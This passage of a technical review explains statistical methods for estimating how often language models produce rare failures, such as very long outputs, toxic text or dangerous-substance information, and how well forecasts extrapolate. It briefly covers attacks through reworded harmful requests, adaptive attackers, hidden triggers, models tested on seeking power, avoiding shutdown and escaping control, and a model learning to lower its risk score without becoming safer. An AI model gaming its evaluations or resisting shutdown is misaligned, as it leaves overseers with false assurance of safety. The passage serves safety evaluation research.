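Here γ measures the correlation within the chains and is zero for the first step because those samples are independent. If γ were 3 in the other four steps of the example, the relative error would rise from 20% to about 36%. Naive sampling could match that with about 264,000 evaluations, so splitting would still save a lot, but only about a third as much as the simple formula suggests. Errors can also carry over between levels because each level starts from the survivors of the previous one. The estimate also has a small bias, but *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods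 for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) describes it as negligible compared with the random error.

Keeping a smaller share of cases would require fewer levels but make each step harder to estimate. Zuev and colleagues found that shares between 0.1 and 0.3 are about equally efficient.

An evaluator can't apply this procedure directly to a log of past conversations, because changing a few words in a logged conversation creates a new one whose probability in real traffic is unknown. Studies of language models have therefore used either an artificial distribution of prompts or the model's own distribution of responses to a fixed prompt.

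### Very long responses from black-box models

Eshra and colleagues built an artificial prompt distribution for their method, RareTrap. The method draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where a small language model, the surrogate, represents its tokens. It then replaces each point with the nearest token to form a prompt. Changing the numbers slightly produces a related prompt, and the probability of any set of numbers is easy to calculate, so subset simulation works as in the example. The evaluator needs only the tested model's responses.

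RareTrap measures two behaviors that waste computing power. One is a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The other is extreme repetition, with a score of at least 0.99 on this scale:

repetition = 1 − *D*₂ × *D*₃ × *D*₄

*D*ₙ is the share of *n*-token sequences in the response that are distinct, so a response that repeats one phrase endlessly scores close to 0.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 878 tokens. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. This put the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens at 3.4 in 10,000, using 3,700 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues don't report how many fewer evaluations this took than naive sampling, but by the formula for independent samples, naive sampling would need about 100,000 to be as precise. The real reduction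 is smaller because the samples are correlated. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, and some open models did so on nearly every prompt.

Eshra and colleagues checked the method by running it five times on each of four combinations of model, prompt distribution and behavior. All four averages fell within the 95% interval from naive sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those tests, so this result is good evidence for moderately rare events but not for extremely rare ones.

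They also say their results are not estimates of deployment prevalence. Changing the surrogate, and therefore the prompts, changed Qwen3.8-27B's estimated rate of extreme repetition from 5.0% to 0.09%. With Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests those prompts had little in common with ordinary use. Using the same prompt distribution for every model can still help compare them, though a different distribution might change their ranking.

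Tied scores are another source of error, and RareTrap doesn't correct for them. If many responses score exactly at the cutoff, 15% of responses might be at or above it, but RareTrap would still multiply by 10%.

Response length is an unusually convenient severity score because a response must reach 878 tokens before it can reach 20,000. Eshra and colleagues did not test harmful content, where progress toward failure is harder to measure.

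### Splitting on internal activations

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's task of estimating how often a target token is a model's top choice. They change the activations just before the model computes its output, rather than changing the input text. The severity score is the target token's output score minus the highest score of any other token. The event occurs when the severity score reaches zero, so it measures how close an unsuccessful attempt came.

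Parulekar and Liu first fit a heavy-tailed bell curve, π, to the activations produced by random inputs. They then use its gradient to propose changes:

new = old + *h* × (gradient of ln π at old) + √(2*h*) × random noise

The gradient pulls the activations toward typical values, while the rising levels move the samples toward the target. The step size *h* controls how far each proposal moves.

This makes the fitted curve the actual reference distribution. If it misrepresents the rare activations, the estimate will be wrong even with unlimited samples, and Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to this problem. In their tuning tests, replacing the curve with a normal distribution raised the error measure by a median factor of about five. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

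Parulekar and Liu checked their estimates against Wu and Hilton's reference rates, which go down to 1 in a billion. Splitting usually did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as diagnostic evidence to combine with tests on real inputs. The models were tiny and the event was a single token, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a harmful response from a large model.

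### Copying promising partial responses

Because a language model writes one token at a time, an evaluator can also pause responses partway through, copy those that seem likely to become harmful, and drop some of the others. Liu and colleagues do this with weighted ensembles, a technique from molecular simulation. The reference distribution is the model's own distribution of responses to one prompt, so the result is an elicitation probability.

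Suppose 1,000 partial responses each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them, with a total weight of 0.01, look risky. The evaluator copies risky responses at random until there are 100, each with a weight of 0.0001. The evaluator also randomly thins the other 990 to 900, each with a weight of 0.0011. The model then continues all 1,000. If five of the risky responses and none of the others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005.

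Copying and thinning preserve each group's total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier. Early in a response, a toxicity score is a poor predictor of how the text will end, so Liu and colleagues first group partial responses by the model's internal representations and switch to the toxicity score later.

They compared this with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which trains a function to guide the sampling. This "twist" function estimates how promising each partial response is, given how it is likely to end. The sampler favors continuations with high twist values, copies the most promising partial responses, and uses weights to correct for both. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) introduced the language-model version.

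Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the toxic-story test from the previous section, where the true rate was about 1.24 in 100,000. The table shows how much estimates from 14,336 responses varied over 40 runs, with the naive figure calculated from the formula:

| Method | Standard deviation ÷ true rate |
|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 237% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 565% |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 386% |
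| Weighted ensemble, best combination of representations and score | 161% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 348% |

The best weighted ensemble gave an estimate about as precise as ordinary sampling would give with 2.2 times as many samples. This is a modest gain, and a single estimate could still be far from the true rate. The true rate is also uncertain because it was estimated from only 13 toxic responses.

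In their test on Llama-3.1-8B, the average weighted-ensemble estimates from 1,024 responses were 14% below the rate from 10,000 ordinary samples for disinformation, 16% below it for hate and 26% above it for illegal goods. The other methods they ran were less accurate. However, the true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which is common enough for naive sampling to work. For disinformation and hate, the weighted-ensemble estimates varied at least as much as naive estimates from 1,024 samples would. They varied less for illegal goods, but with only five runs per category, that is weak evidence of an advantage.

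Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In a separate test with a different story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after drawing the samples. Reusing the Angell method's samples gave an estimate 58% too low. Estimates from three weighted ensembles that used internal representations were within about 2% of the new rate on average, because the original model had written all the responses in those ensembles.

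Twisted sequential Monte Carlo depends on how well the evaluator can train the twist function. The ideal function would give the exact probability that a partial response ends in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that its value before the first token is the probability the evaluator wants to estimate. Calculating it directly would require summing over about 10⁴⁷ continuations for just ten tokens of GPT-2's output.

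An approximation has to learn from sampled responses, which rarely include the event. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* identifies this sparse training signal as a major difficulty and reduces it by repeatedly refining the base model. In the Llama test by Liu and colleagues, the standard method found no harmful responses to the illegal-goods request, although 1,024 ordinary samples would contain two or three on average.

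In August 2026, Liu and three of the same colleagues released *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, which combines twisting with adaptive levels. Intermediate levels could let the twist function start learning before the first failure appears. The weighted-ensemble comparison used only the standard version, so it doesn't show whether the levels help.

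### Rewriting the ends of responses

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain whose states are complete responses. At each step, they cut the current response at some point, have the model write a new ending, and decide whether to keep the new version. The chain samples from a distribution that favors high scores:

*P*_b(*y*) ∝ *P*(*y*) × exp(*b* × score(*y*))

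When *b* is zero, this is the model's own distribution, and a larger *b* favors higher scores more strongly. If all responses have the same length and the original model writes the new ending, the chain accepts the change with probability:

min(1, exp(*b* × (new score − old score)))

Dorman and colleagues raised *b* in ten stages and combined all the samples, using weights to recover the original probabilities. Their method is importance sampling with several proposals, but it approaches the rare event gradually, as splitting does.

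They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, by generating 100-token continuations of one opening. One of their two scores was a readability formula based on word and sentence length, and the rare event was text far too hard for a child. Using the chains, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than they could with naive sampling, with about 400 million generated tokens for each method. Many of the hardest texts they found were long strings of repeated syllables, to which the model assigned a high probability.

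Naive sampling was used to check the estimates for more common scores, but it produced too few extreme texts to confirm the lowest estimates. For those, Dorman and colleagues checked whether the chains had settled and discarded any that hadn't. When they compared estimates from half of each chain with those from the full chain, some of the lowest changed by nearly their entire value. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

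Yang and colleagues tested the staged method on events whose probabilities they could verify. It worked for moderately common events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the small changes between successive responses, which make it hard to reach an isolated group of failures. They were testing a competitor to their own method, Iterative Unalignment, but their explanation is plausible, and Dorman and colleagues did not independently verify their lowest estimates. The two results are also compatible, because text can become gradually harder to read, while a required word is either present or absent.

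### When the score doesn't lead to the failure

Splitting works only if the score rises on the way to the failure. Suppose the score is 1 if an agent deletes a customer's database and 0 otherwise. If 1,000 runs contain no deletions, they all score zero. The evaluator then can't pick out the most severe tenth to keep and is back to naive sampling.

Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother substitute score in such cases. This score could give the agent points for obtaining permission to delete files, opening the database and drafting a delete command. The final step would still count actual deletions. But if 30% of deletions happen without these warning signs, splitting will discard those runs at the lower levels, and the estimate will be about 30% too low however many samples the evaluator uses. A weighted ensemble avoids this bias by keeping some runs in every group, but it would still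 rarely find those deletions. Copying an agent's run partway through also requires copying its files and the state of its tools.

If a model grades severity, selecting the highest-scoring cases can also select cases that the model mistakenly scored too high. In the worked example, the evaluator could have experts check the 300 final cases and multiply the estimate by the share that are real failures. The uncertainty would be larger than for 300 independent cases, because many of the final cases descend from the same survivors.

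When failures can arise by several separate routes, the estimate can have a large error even if the score is good. Suppose 90% of failures take one form, only 1 in 1,000 ordinary responses resembles it, and small changes can't turn other responses into it. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 samples resembles that form. In that case, no later level will contain it either, and the estimate will be about a tenth of the true rate.

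Nothing within that run would reveal the mistake. Repeating the procedure with new starting samples probably would, because runs that included the missing form would give much higher estimates. But if only 1 in a million responses resembled that form, almost every run would miss it and give a similar, wrong estimate. A larger first sample would help more than longer chains, which can only produce responses near those already found.

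## Extrapolating from common failures to rarer ones

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 uses. Over a million independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%.

With extrapolation, the evaluator measures how quickly failures become rarer over a range where they are still common enough to measure, then assumes that the trend continues. One example is Quadratic Logit Decomposition, from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Importance sampling and splitting instead try to make the rare failures happen during the test.

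### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

A test that samples each prompt once records only whether the model failed. Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's elicitation probability instead, which shows how close the model came to failing even if it gave a safe answer. Their forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw *m* evaluation prompts at random from the distribution expected in deployment, and measure each one's elicitation probability *e*.
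2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *e*).
3. Take the ten highest scores. About *i*/*m* of all prompts should score at least as high as the *i*-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
5. Extend the line. One prompt in *n* should score above −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability.

The double logarithm spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so the extended line can never predict a probability above 100%. Suppose the line puts the riskiest prompt in 100 at 1 in 10,000 and the riskiest in 1,000 at 1 in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then shrinks −ln *e* by a quarter:

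| Number of prompts | Forecast for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in large samples, justifies using a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution as the sample grows. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly exponential, so prompts become rarer by about the same factor with each equal increase in score.

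Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Like training, drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is a kind of optimization. The analogy is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the other two types of tail or show that 1,000 prompts are enough for the tail to look straight.

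### Three kinds of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The last column continues the example for a deployment of 100,000 prompts:

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among the *n* prompts | About 2% |
| Behavior frequency | Share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold | 1 in 26,000 exceed 1% |
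| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the *n* prompts once | About 54% |

Estimating the aggregate risk requires assuming that the less risky prompts follow the same curve. The aggregate risk is far higher than the worst-query risk because many small probabilities add up.

Behavior frequency can differ greatly from prevalence. If the model in the invented population always fails in 1,000 of its 10 million conversations, the behavior frequency at a 10% threshold is 1 in 10,000, the same as the prevalence. If it instead fails 5% of the time in each of the 20,000 risky conversations, the prevalence is unchanged, but the behavior frequency is zero because 5% is below the threshold.

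### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers forecast worst-query risk from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They also tried a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

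| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Underestimates matter because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

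Sampling every prompt thousands of times would have taken too much computing power, so in most of these tests Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, or a keyword within it. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the probability of one sentence may be much lower than the probability that it gives a harmful answer at all.

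A smaller test sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing the keyword anywhere. The average error in forecasting worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. The lower error is encouraging, but the deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, and 500 responses can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 500.

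The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and escaping control, using 100,000 different system prompts. The average error for individual questions was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half that of the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

### Forecasts for reworded requests

Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentences with their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any response that the grader considers harmful. They also made forecasts for unseen prompts without fitting a tail. If *F*(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then:

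chance that the worst of *n* new prompts exceeds τ = 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests to forecast the risk in the other 70%. The forecasts were close to the actual results.

That test was easier than forecasting a real deployment. The held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets. The formula also can't forecast a risk higher than any in the evaluation set, because *F*(τ) is then 1 and the forecast is zero.

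The earlier results for Phi-4 showed that a harmless rewording can raise a prompt's risk by orders of magnitude, so an evaluation set needs varied wording as well as varied subjects. A line fitted only to the original wordings would not account for how often users phrase requests in the riskier ways.

### Blending a safe and a less safe model

Extrapolation can also start from a model that fails more often. Logit path extrapolation, introduced in May 2026, uses blends of the model under test and a less safe version, such as one whose tendency to refuse has been removed. At each token, the evaluator averages the two models' logits, the scores that determine the next token's probability, and samples from the result. The evaluator measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to the model under test.

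Suppose a response is harmful if and only if the first token agrees to help. The less safe model agrees half the time and the safe one 1 time in 10,000:

| Share of the safe model in the blend | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.99% |
| 75% | 0.10% |
| 100% | 0.01% |

A line through the rates at 25% and 50% predicts 1.2 failures per 10,000 for the safe model, close to the true rate of 1. But extending the line magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 responses at each blend, the evaluator would see about 91 failures at 25% and 10 at 50%, and the forecast would have a standard error of roughly a factor of 2.6. Sampling 2,000 responses directly from the safe model would probably find no failures.

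One test of logit path extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B and harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify the requests that the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit path extrapolation did this as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. This saving applies to sorting prompts into two groups, and estimating each prompt's rate precisely could require more responses. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model directly as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues recommend.

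The developers caution that the evaluator needs a second model in which the behavior is more common, and that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere. In the one-token example, the line is nearly straight because blending changes the log-odds of each token at a constant rate. A longer response depends on many tokens, and the total probability of all harmful responses need not follow a straight line.

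### Estimating the slope from a single blend

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduce the number of responses that need grading. They compare a model before and after it is trained to write secure code, then reverse the training's changes to the token probabilities and continue in the same direction beyond the original model until insecure code is common. To choose how far to go, they measure how much the distribution of responses has shifted, which requires no grading.

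They then grade one batch of 1,024 responses. For each failure *y*, they calculate how fast the logarithm of its probability changes with the strength α of the reversal. The average over all failures gives the slope of the log failure rate, so one batch provides both a point and a direction:

slope = average over failures of d ln *P*_α(*y*)/dα

forecast = failure rate in the batch × exp[slope × (target α − batch α)]

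In tests on Qwen3-8B, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few per 100,000. The method reduced grading more than sampling. On short code expressions, it needed about 50,200 responses, of which 14,300 were graded. The tests covered only one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

The forecast depends on where the evaluator measures the slope. The curve flattens as the failure rate approaches 100%, because the rate can't rise much further. A line fitted there is too shallow and overestimates the safe model's failure rate.

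Another problem is that the less safe model may fail in different ways. In the earlier example of direct instructions and fictional stories, if the blends produced only the instructions, extrapolating the line could give an estimate one tenth of the true rate.

In one case from Reichherzer and colleagues, the batch contained none of the failing programs found by directly sampling the target. Importance sampling from that batch gave an estimate 77 times too low, but the line's estimate was only 31% too high. The line apparently worked because other kinds of failure made up more of the total as the first ones became rare, so the total kept falling at a steady pace. That won't always happen, and in another case with little overlap, the line's estimate was about eight times too low.

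### When the tail doesn't follow the trend

All these forecasts assume that the unobserved part of a curve continues the observed part. A separate rare trigger breaks this assumption. Suppose the model in the invented population always fails on its 1,000 dangerous conversations, which contain some unusual trigger, and almost never fails otherwise. If a trigger occurs in a share *r* of prompts, the chance that the evaluation set misses it and the deployment contains it is:

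(1 − *r*)^*m* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*]

If a trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 prompts, there is about a 90% chance that it will be absent from 1,000 evaluation prompts but present in 90,000 deployment prompts. The ten highest evaluation scores then all come from prompts without the trigger, and a line fitted to them may predict a worst-query risk near zero when the true value is 100%. A more flexible curve wouldn't help, because the evaluation set contains no information about the trigger.

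*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the Gumbel forecast on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. Each prompt's score was the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models tested, by a factor of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst. These are worst cases from very small evaluation sets, so they don't show how large the typical error would be with 1,000 prompts.

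Forecasts can also be too high. For a similar offensive-word score on the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average when made from 1,000 prompts, but too high when made from 5,000 or 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some scores level off near a maximum while the forecast line keeps rising.

Even if the tail is straight, a line fitted through ten random points tends to be too steep. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the formula Jones and colleagues use implies that the average forecast would be right for a deployment about 460 times as large as the evaluation set. This may partly explain why they overestimated more often than they underestimated.

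Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest prompts lie closer to the line. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, models fine-tuned with their first method couldn't give usable replies, but a gentler version reduced the error about threefold. They warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so evaluators should check the model with measurements not used in training.

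A new use can make the forecast wrong even if it adds very little traffic. If 2 prompts in a million come from a new feature and are far riskier than the rest, the overall distribution barely changes, but those prompts will probably determine the worst result among a million prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their tails.

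Adaptive attackers violate the assumption that prompts are independent draws. In the worked example, only about 1 random prompt in 6.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%, but an attacker who revises each prompt after seeing the response might find such a prompt in a few hundred attempts. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to attackers who don't adapt, so a developer shouldn't use such a forecast to decide how well a model will withstand a determined attacker who does.

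### Checking a forecast on held-out data

An evaluator with 100,000 scored prompts can fit the line to 1,000 of them and compare the forecast with the rest. The *j*-th highest of *N* held-out scores tests the forecast for a deployment of about *N*/*j* prompts, so one split checks many sizes. Repeating this with new random splits shows how often the forecast is too low and by how much. Other ways of splitting the data test other assumptions:

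| Split | What it tests |
|---|---|
| At random | Whether the trend continues in more prompts of the same kind |
| By request, with all rewordings on the same side | Whether the forecast works for new requests |
| By date | Whether it survives changes in use |
| With one kind of prompt only in the held-out set | How badly a missing trigger would affect it |

The last split can produce much larger errors. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line only to the mildest family of prompts in the password game and tested it on the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

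For blended models, the evaluator can fit the line to the blends with the most failures and predict the failure rate of a blend closer to the safe model, where direct sampling is still practical. Reichherzer and colleagues also calculate an importance-sampling estimate from the same batch. A large gap between this estimate and the extrapolated one is a reason to collect more data, though both can be wrong in the same direction.

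Passing these checks doesn't validate a forecast far beyond the data. If the evaluator fits a new line to all 100,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10 million, there is still a 90% chance that the data contain no example of a one-in-a-million trigger. Checking real traffic after release can reveal such a trigger, but only after users have encountered it.

Two extrapolations of the same event's probability can differ enormously when there is no direct count to check them against. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (2018) estimated the probability of an event in a simulated system at about 10⁻²¹, while an existing extrapolation method gave about 10⁻⁴¹. The paper could not explain this difference of 20 orders of magnitude, but it favored the higher figure as the more cautious choice for a risk assessment.
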